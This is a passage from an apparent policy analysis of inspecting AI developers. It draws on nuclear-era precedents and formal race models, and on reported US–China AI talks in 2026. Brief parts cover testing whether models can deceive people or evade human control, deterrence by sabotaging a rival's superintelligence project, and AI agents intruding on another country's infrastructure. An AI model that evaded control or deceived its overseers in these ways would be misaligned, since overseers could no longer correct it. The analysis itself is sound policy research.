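An AI laggard could have all three kinds of weakness, and the table gives examples. The entries are inferences from the older cases and how developers work, and the last column gives a rough judgement.

| Weakness | What a rival could do with it | What investors or partners might conclude | How much outsiders already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few chips | Estimate when the laggard could train a bigger model | The company can't serve the customers it has signed up | Rough national totals |
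| Low yields in domestic chip factories | Restrict the machines and parts the factories need most | Domestic chips won't replace foreign ones soon | Little that is reliable |
| Smuggled or rented foreign chips | Close the supply route | The supply could stop at any time | That it happens, but less about who does it and how |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Block the accounts and demand penalties | The company would fall behind without its rival | That it happens, but the scale is disputed |

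Yield is the share of a factory's chips that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month and each wafer holds 60 chips. At a yield of 30 percent it produces 180,000 working chips a month, and at 60 percent it produces 360,000. A rival that can estimate the number of wafers from sales of machines and materials would still be uncertain about output by a factor of two.

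The rival could learn the factory's yield without inspectors visiting it. If they counted 2.16 million new domestic chips in the country's data centres over a year, the rival could divide that by 12 and infer a yield of 30 percent, as long as the factory had no other customers. So a chip count, the least sensitive inspection for a leader, could reveal one of the most important weaknesses of a laggard with a struggling chip industry.

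Foreign chips create a more immediate danger for the laggard, because the leader could use their serial numbers to find the supplier and close the supply route. The laggard could offer only the total number of chips, without serial numbers, but inspectors would then find it harder to notice if the same chips appeared at two sites.

Training data could expose a similar dependence, since Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models. American companies already know this happens, but if an inspector found those outputs in the training data, the companies could work out which accounts had collected them and block those accounts.

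Like France in 1933, investors and partners care whether a company can keep its promises. A customer who wants a cheap model today may not mind how the developer trained it, but a foreign government planning to run public services on the developer's models for ten years would mind if each new version depended on access to a rival's models and on smuggled chips. An American developer that leads on capability could have the same problem if it had promised customers more computing than it could supply. It might then resist a simple count of its chips more strongly than a smaller company with fewer promises.

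The Iraqi case applies mainly to governments. A state may run its police surveillance and censorship in the same data centres where companies train models, so inspectors checking a training run might learn how the state watches its own citizens. A government that has told the public its chip industry is catching up might also not want foreign inspectors to report how many chips the country imports. As in the Soviet Union, some resistance may come from further down. Managers who have exaggerated their yields to win subsidies have a reason to tell their government that inspections would endanger national security.

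### Weaknesses that outsiders already know

An inspector does little harm by confirming a weakness that outsiders already know about. In 2021 independent researchers, using commercial satellite images, found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in western China. After that, China had little to lose by admitting that the silos existed, and secrecy protected only what the pictures couldn't show, such as how many of them held missiles. British defence budgets were public in the 1930s, so France could already tell that Britain was spending little.

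Iraq's behaviour offers some support, since it repeatedly admitted things once it believed the inspectors knew them. The clearest case came in August 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to the inspectors. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed everything Kamil knew that the government hadn't yet declared. Iraq then admitted it all and led the inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm that Kamil owned.

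Khrushchev's remark at the buffet is the best answer to this reply, because he objected that the flights would confirm what each side partly knew. Confirmation can greatly help an attacker who has to get everything right. Suppose a country has 20 missile sites, and its rival has a guess about the location of each that is 80 percent likely to be correct. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. Even at 95 percent for each site, it is only 36 percent. A single inspection that confirmed every location could lead a reckless leader to consider an attack that nobody would otherwise risk.

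Most AI weaknesses don't work this way. A rival can miss a few of a laggard's data centres and still get a useful estimate of its computing power. If it missed 4 of 20 equally sized sites, its estimate would be only a fifth too low. Outside estimates already put American computing power far above China's, so a count that changed the ratio slightly would affect few decisions. Chip yields, supply routes and sources of training data are different, because outsiders know much less about them and a rival could use the details.

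The reply is also weaker for allies and investors than for rivals. An ally that suspects a guarantee is weak can carry on as before, but an official report would force its government to respond, since its voters and enemies would see the report too. An investor may tolerate a rumour about smuggled chips until an inspector confirms it, because ignoring a confirmed violation could bring legal trouble.

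A party that gives up a secret nobody suspected may also lose the other side's trust. In 1995, Iraq admitted to work on biological weapons that the United Nations hadn't known about. The admissions were mostly honest, but Western governments took them as proof that Iraq was a skilled liar, and they trusted its later statements even less. An AI laggard that had declared only legally bought chips would face the same problem if inspectors found a few thousand smuggled ones. The chips might not break the agreement, but the other side would have good reason to doubt everything else the laggard had declared.

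## Why either side might accept inspection

Most governments have agreed to let international inspectors into their nuclear plants, even though inspections can expose secrets and weaknesses. They usually got something in return, such as technology, trade or some protection from a rival. The side ahead or the side behind in AI might accept inspection for similar reasons, but each reason depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

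### Payment for giving up research

A leader can offer a laggard something in return for no longer pursuing the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models when such a bargain would hold with nobody to enforce it. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

Two states do AI research, and one starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, and nobody knows in advance which one. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. An ordinary discovery benefits only the leader until the other state has it too, and then both share the benefit equally.

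Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing for good. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

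In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period from then on, and the loser loses 4. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, while losing the race instead of winning it would lower it by 5. A deal in which the leader shares and the laggard gives up the race works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough to race instead of sharing. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails whatever the size of the lead, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

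The main result of *The IAEA Solution* is that the gap must be neither too large nor too small, but this holds only when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind gives up without getting anything in return. If they are worth a lot, both states race regardless of the gap.

Sharing knowledge can prevent a race where cash payments would fail, although money would be simpler to hand over. Under a cash deal, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still has a chance. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

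In this model, the laggard agrees to hold back its research in exchange for what the leader shares, and some deals survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. A laggard that cheated would have to pay for the research and risk an accident that exposed it, which may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is far off. In other cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, won't share anything without inspectors. The laggard then has a good reason to invite them. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

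The leader may also have to accept inspection. In another version of the model, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. If the leader finds nothing for a long time, it has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. An inspector who could confirm that the leader had made no new discoveries would prevent this.

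Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten years. The final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA inspections.

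The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. The link between help and non-proliferation became clearer after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began requiring the countries they helped to join non-proliferation agreements.

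Belfield proposes a similar trade for AI. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its oversight of AI. Governments could likewise let only domestic companies that submit to oversight build up large numbers of chips. A side that is behind and short of chips would then have a strong reason to admit inspectors, though a weaker one if it could smuggle chips or make its own.

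The premise most likely to fail for AI is that the leader can offer the laggard something useful without also helping it build what it has promised not to build. A country can run a power reactor without being able to make bomb fuel, and inspectors can concentrate on the plants that could make it. But the chips and training methods behind a good commercial AI model are also what a developer needs for the next, more powerful one. In the theoretical model, the laggard's growing knowledge makes the leader keep its word, but a real government might see only that it was strengthening a rival.

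### The same rules for the leader

The non-proliferation treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and Italy were building nuclear industries that would compete with American firms. They feared that inspectors would take up their companies' time and carry away trade secrets, while American companies would have neither problem.

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer this complaint. He said that once inspections began under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

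The United States gave up little by making the offer. The treaty allowed it to have nuclear weapons, so confirming that no uranium had gone missing from an American power station would not verify any promise. The inspections would show that the United States was willing to live with the rules it wanted others to accept. American power companies would have to keep the same records and host the same visits as German ones. American officials had been saying that inspections wouldn't hurt business, and if the officials were wrong, American businesses would now be hurt too.

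In practice, the burden of inspection was never equal. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980. The United States lists the eligible plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The IAEA has inspected only a few at a time, because its budget is limited and it has little reason to check whether a country with thousands of warheads is diverting fuel from its power stations.

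It is also hard to say how much the offer achieved, because it removed one objection among several. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970, but neither ratified it until the mid-1970s. West Germany had also changed governments a month before signing, and the European Community's existing nuclear inspectors wanted a role in the new system.

An AI leader that wanted to inspect others could open its own commercial data centres on the same terms. The weakest assumption here is that it could separate its civilian work from its national security work and still have something worth inspecting. The United States made its bombs in separate plants, so visits to power stations revealed nothing about them. But a leading AI company may sell the same model to hospitals and to the armed forces. If the leader excluded everything with military uses, it might exclude all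 its best models, and the offer would look empty. If it excluded nothing, inspectors would see what it most wanted to protect.

Johnson's offer worked as a gesture because the Germans were worried about an unfair burden on their companies. A similar offer would do little to reassure a side that is behind in AI and wants to hide smuggled chips or poor factory yields.

### Showing strength to get help

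The side behind sometimes wants the leader to know exactly how good its own abilities are. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and then started work on a hydrogen bomb. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapons designs.

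Britain seems to have earned this access by showing that it could develop atomic weapons itself. The American law behind the agreement allowed such exchanges only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing them. This condition also made the exchange safer for the side ahead, since a country that already had the bomb would learn less from American secrets than one starting from nothing.

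The dates complicate this account. Britain's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb, in May 1957, produced an explosion of about 300 kilotons, when its designers had hoped for a megaton, and the first real success came on 8 November. But President Eisenhower had already promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan in late October that he would ask Congress to change the law. The successful test can't have won that promise, although it may have helped to persuade Congress. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, three weeks before the promise, and Washington badly wanted closer cooperation with its allies. Britain's atomic bombs also already met the condition in the law.

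Britain also gained from looking stronger than it was, because the public took the disappointing tests of May 1957 for successful hydrogen bombs. That advantage could not have survived the 1958 meetings, where British and American weapons designers compared their work in detail. By then Britain had a working hydrogen bomb, but it still chose to build a version of an American warhead for its own forces, which suggests that access to American designs was worth more to it than keeping its own designs secret.

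The side that is behind could accept inspection to get something in return. For example, a developer in a country friendly to the United States might let American experts test an unreleased model in order to win chips or a research partnership. Startups do something similar when they let a possible buyer examine their technology.

The premise most likely to fail for AI is that the leader will help a laggard that proves its strength. The United States did not offer France a comparable agreement after France tested an atomic bomb in February 1960. A Chinese developer that proved it was close to the American frontier could expect even less help. This reason to accept inspection therefore applies to allies and business partners, but hardly at all to the rivals whose agreement matters most.

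### Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

A careless race can hurt both sides, and exaggerated fears of the other side can make a race more careless. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Inspectors might calm such fears by reporting how far each side had got, but two models of technology races lead to partly conflicting conclusions about whether they would.

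The older model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016), has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that succeeds is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

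Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know this. The weaker team drops all precautions and scores 1.2. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.3 and win with slightly less. So the team that was ahead from the start has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5, the stronger team could choose full safety.

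The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for two teams under three conditions.

| Race | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first race, capability matters much more than cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, danger arises whenever the two are close, which happens more often. In the second race, capability matters little and the teams are less hostile. This race can be safer when each team knows both capabilities, because the stronger team can see when it has room to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information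 increases the danger is therefore broader than their results support.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two states but let luck affect who wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in score improves a state's chances. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and over 99 percent if it is 50. At infinite decisiveness, their model becomes the older one.

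When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so both states take more care. Care increases most between close rivals who know each other's strength, because they had been cutting the most corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, mutual knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below. The difference above 6 may be modest, since the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a disaster risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is mutual or private at the extreme where the slightest lead always wins.

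The two models therefore disagree mainly because the older one assumes that a tiny lead settles everything. Stafford and Trager also object that both models cover a single contest, so the competitors can't make a deal and punish each other for breaking it. In a longer relationship, knowing what the other side is doing also makes a deal possible, a benefit neither model includes.

Historical examples offer only loose support. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the missile race of the late 1950s might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had. But the American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. They cite Sputnik as an example of the opposite effect, because it showed the Americans that a close rival was ahead and pushed them to speed up their own satellite programme. Their example of safe secrecy is South Africa, which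 assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. None of its neighbours was close to building one, so this case is weak evidence about close rivals.

A wide gap between the two sides can lower or raise the risk, depending partly on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk in an earlier model when hostility is high.

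Either side could want inspections on the premise that learning the true gap would make both more careful, but for AI that premise is the one most likely to fail. The best American and Chinese models are months apart. If both governments believe that a small lead could grow into a lasting monopoly, they are in a highly decisive race, in which proof that the rival is close makes both less careful.

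An inspection of safety practices might avoid this problem, because it needn't reveal who is ahead. It would also address a danger in an extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care. AI laggards also train and release powerful models, so a leader has reason to want the laggard's precautions checked, and might have to accept checks on its own in return.

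### Avoiding sabotage

A leader about to pull far ahead may have to worry about an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The idea is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

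The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that if a state builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals are worse off whether or not it keeps control. If it keeps control, it can undermine its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore probably threaten to disrupt the project, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat alone might stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They think the right measures could turn this impulse towards sabotage into stable deterrence.

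If they are right, a state that isn't building superintelligence has a reason to prove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader built superintelligence. An attack would certainly stop the project, but the rival would lose 20 to retaliation. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 20 percent. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, it attacks even though the leader has no such project.

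The leader lets in inspectors who would find a real project half the time and never raise a false alarm. They find nothing, so the rival lowers its estimate of the chance that a project exists to about 18 percent and doesn't attack. But if the inspectors also learned enough about the data centres to halve the cost of an attack, the rival would attack at any estimate above 10 percent. For a clean report to protect the leader, the inspectors would then have to find a real project about three times in four. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, with the attack as the conflict.

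Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal allows. A leader whose project is invisible has no reason to invite inspectors in, but one whose rival can see a huge data centre and not what it is computing has the most to gain from showing that the work is harmless.

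*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and cyber defences may eventually make covert sabotage impossible. Missile attack would then be the only remaining threat, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts deterrence through sabotage, and traces the idea to the premise that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the world, even against nuclear-armed opponents. A leading country that rejects this premise has less reason to expect an attack.

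TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, has recommended that the United States prepare for China developing artificial general intelligence first. His options begin with sabotage, including cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missile strikes are the last and most dangerous option, so the headline overstates his advice. This is one analyst's view, not government policy, but a Chinese developer could reasonably take it as a sign that it would need protection if it took the lead.

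Inspections have not reliably provided such protection. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq had placed under IAEA inspection. Israel was less worried about what Iraq was doing there at the time than about what the reactor would let Iraq do later. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while IAEA inspectors were visiting regularly.

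The premise most likely to fail for AI is therefore that a clean report would satisfy a frightened rival. A data centre that breaks no rule today could start a forbidden training run next week, while Iraq would have needed much longer to use a reactor to make a bomb. To reassure the rival, inspectors would have to stay on the site or monitor it continuously, and by staying they would learn more of what an attacker needs.

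## The United States and China in 2026

On 26 September 2026, the day after Chinese President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington, President Donald Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He claimed the United States led by at least a year and said some people thought it was two. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

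Trump sounded like a leader protecting an advantage, but he wasn't talking directly about inspection. "Integrate" suggests joint projects or shared technology. He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress, and "they" could mean China or the American executives who had called for a slowdown.

On the same day, both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They would also hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither step conflicts with Trump's remarks, because a government can warn a rival about an accident without letting anyone inspect its models.

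The plan for a dialogue came out of the two leaders' May summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round in September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the talks produced a proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

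That first round was part of the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials discussing AI safety were therefore also bargaining over tariffs, which makes it easier to trade a concession on one subject for one on another. But an agreement on inspections would also need defence and intelligence officials, who know what an inspector might see.

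### The November talks

In a speech in early November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had suggested similar exchanges, including on how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It noted that technical research on frontier AI safety is newer in China. The United States would therefore probably give more than it received, so Trump's rule against opening up has exceptions, although sharing test methods with a rival reveals much less than sharing the scores of one's own models.

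The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The investor Stephen Wu said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers on each side.

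A harder problem is getting the other side to believe a message sent through the channel. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines American or Chinese AI agents getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the message alone proves nothing, as in Fearon's account of why rivals ignore each other's announcements. The agents' logs would be better evidence, but they could also reveal the agents' abilities and how their developer controls them. Even a hotline therefore involves a transparency–security trade-off, though a government can decide each time how much to reveal.

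Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector would need to see how each country's armed forces use their software.

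The next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or whether anyone raised verification, which was not on Bessent's list of topics.

The Chinese plans came closer to verification. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on a conversation with someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It lists three directions for the November talks: agreeing on how to classify risks, settling the rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. The reporting rules would cover which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. Such rules need some way to discover incidents that a government kept quiet about, which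 means verification, although the post doesn't use the word.

### How big officials say the lead is

Trump's estimate of one to two years is longer than the seven or eight months that Epoch and CAISI measured. He may have been counting unreleased models, or including chips, or just boasting. Bessent said separately that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them.

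Chinese state media describe a closer contest. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites the 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index and compares the prices of Chinese and American models. But the article also acknowledges that China is behind, quoting Chen Jing, of a Beijing research institute, who says the United States has advantages in advanced chips, foundation models and capital. He sees China's strengths in its large market, industry and range of applications.

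Protecting a bluff is a weak explanation for American reluctance to accept inspection. If Trump's figure is too high, inspection could expose the exaggeration. But CAISI, part of the same government, has already published the shorter estimate, which a government trying to exaggerate its lead would have had good reason to keep private. The bluff could still work if Beijing suspects a bigger hidden lead, but there is no public evidence that it does.

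### What China says about oversight

At the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. In July 2026, Xi made safety one of the four pillars of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

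These statements are about the principle of oversight, and a government can support international oversight without saying who may enter its data centres. A multilateral body may also suit China better than a bilateral deal, because China could look for allies in it and the United States would not be the only inspector. Beijing dislikes groups that leave it out. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

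Some Chinese scholars support more checking of AI than their government does. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, who is also at Tsinghua, recommends rigorous testing before release, including tests of whether a model can write attack code or deceive people. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, held by others as well as the developers. Dong says modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. None of this requires a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre, and a country that is ahead and worried about revealing its methods could accept much of it too.

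In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri also proposes that the two governments' dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

Some Chinese experts support AI oversight but oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, several prominent Chinese experts opposed the latest calls to slow down, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made on 30 November. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards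 and mandatory incident reports. He said the pace of AI development should depend on evidence and market conditions, not on appeals from powerful people with a stake in the result.

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who moderated the discussion, agreed with the Americans that AI has begun to help improve itself, but he didn't favour slowing down either. None of these experts spoke for the government. They accept the danger, and even some of the oversight, but reject the limit that American developers want the oversight to support.

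### Scholars from both countries on verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation in AI safety, released *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers argue that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that someone could check, and discuss joint research on checking methods that both sides would trust. Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had worked on the earlier study by Bucknall and colleagues, which found some kinds of verification research suitable for rivals to work on together.

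Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight would probably worry the side ahead most, while infrastructure checks would probably worry the side behind most. A mathematical proof could confirm a claim while revealing very little else, which would suit both. Combining all three could let each government provide the kind of access that harms it least.

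The paper says that its mechanisms vary in maturity, and that the two countries would need more research, testing, and contact with officials and industry to find arrangements both accept. It adds that governments may need more ambitious measures when AI is more capable. Starting with research makes sense, since researchers can develop a method before any government has promised to use it.

Past cooperation between the two countries is only partly encouraging. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on technology for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The work stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and not because of any problem with the technology. Joint research on AI verification could end the same way. Spying allegations involving the chip company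 Nvidia surfaced just before the Shenzhen summit, though Trump said he wouldn't raise them there.

In the 1990s talks on a nuclear test ban, China didn't refuse inspections outright, but it wanted them to be rare and not based on American claims alone. Its negotiators objected to letting a country demand an inspection on the basis of its own intelligence, a rule that favoured the United States because of its satellites. They also wanted inspections to be hard to approve. The 1996 treaty requires the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council for an on-site inspection.

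Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the American and Soviet START treaties as evidence that two powers can accept intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. He thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today, but may do so if they come to believe there is no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe. The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because the superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces when they signed the first START treaty in 1991, so neither had a lead to protect. As a first step, Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Disclosing model capabilities would be harder for the United States, because it would directly reveal its lead.

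### Why Washington is reluctant

American policy in November fits a wish to protect a lead. Besides the supply-chain declaration, the Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A government working this hard to keep China from catching up would not want inspectors to give China another way to do so.

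But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that confidence in the US lead also gives Trump more room to approve discussions on AI. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump may feel safe talking because he doesn't think he needs an agreement.

It is harder to assess whether fear of exposing something other than methods plays a part. Barnett notes that states may be unwilling to open sensitive military data centres. In June, according to Tsinghua CISS, the Trump administration used an executive order and a presidential memorandum to put AI safety firmly within a national security framework, which could make American officials more protective of the sites inspectors would want to see. No public statement gives this fear as a reason for refusing inspection, but a government would be unlikely to announce a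 weak point.

The best-supported explanation is that the Trump administration doesn't want to slow down, even if it could verify that China had slowed down too. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He made no exception for rules that inspectors could enforce.

Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason when an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate how hard it is to know whether a rival is keeping its word. Inspections could at least partly address Vance's worry, but not Trump's objection to the limits themselves.

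If American developers worked at half their usual pace while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. A seven-month lead would last 14 months, and an 18-month lead would last three years. The lead might last longer, since Chinese developers partly follow American releases. Someone who believes Trump's figure could therefore try a slowdown for a year or two without checking on China. Trump instead treats the size of the lead as a reason to keep going, which suggests that he isn't rejecting a slowdown because he doubts Chinese compliance.

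Being ahead of a rival and being able to inspect it are two ways to make slowing down safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow down, but he argues that democracies can do so only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead as large as possible. Qian thinks this will never produce a slowdown, because Americans react less to the measured gap than to anything that makes China look threatening. In her view, people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and a few impressive examples for the whole industry. If she is right, a larger lead would not bring the United States any closer to accepting limits or the inspectors who would enforce them.

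### Why Beijing is interested

China may want a dialogue in order to slow the United States, as the National Institute for Public Policy believes. The public evidence for this is thin, and the Chinese experts in Hong Kong argued against the American calls for a slowdown. But they were mostly talking about China's own development, and a government can refuse to slow down while hoping that its rival will.

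China's position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1964, because a cap on training that took effect today would keep China in second place. Beijing could also narrow the gap by getting the American chip restrictions lifted. It threatened countermeasures over the November rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

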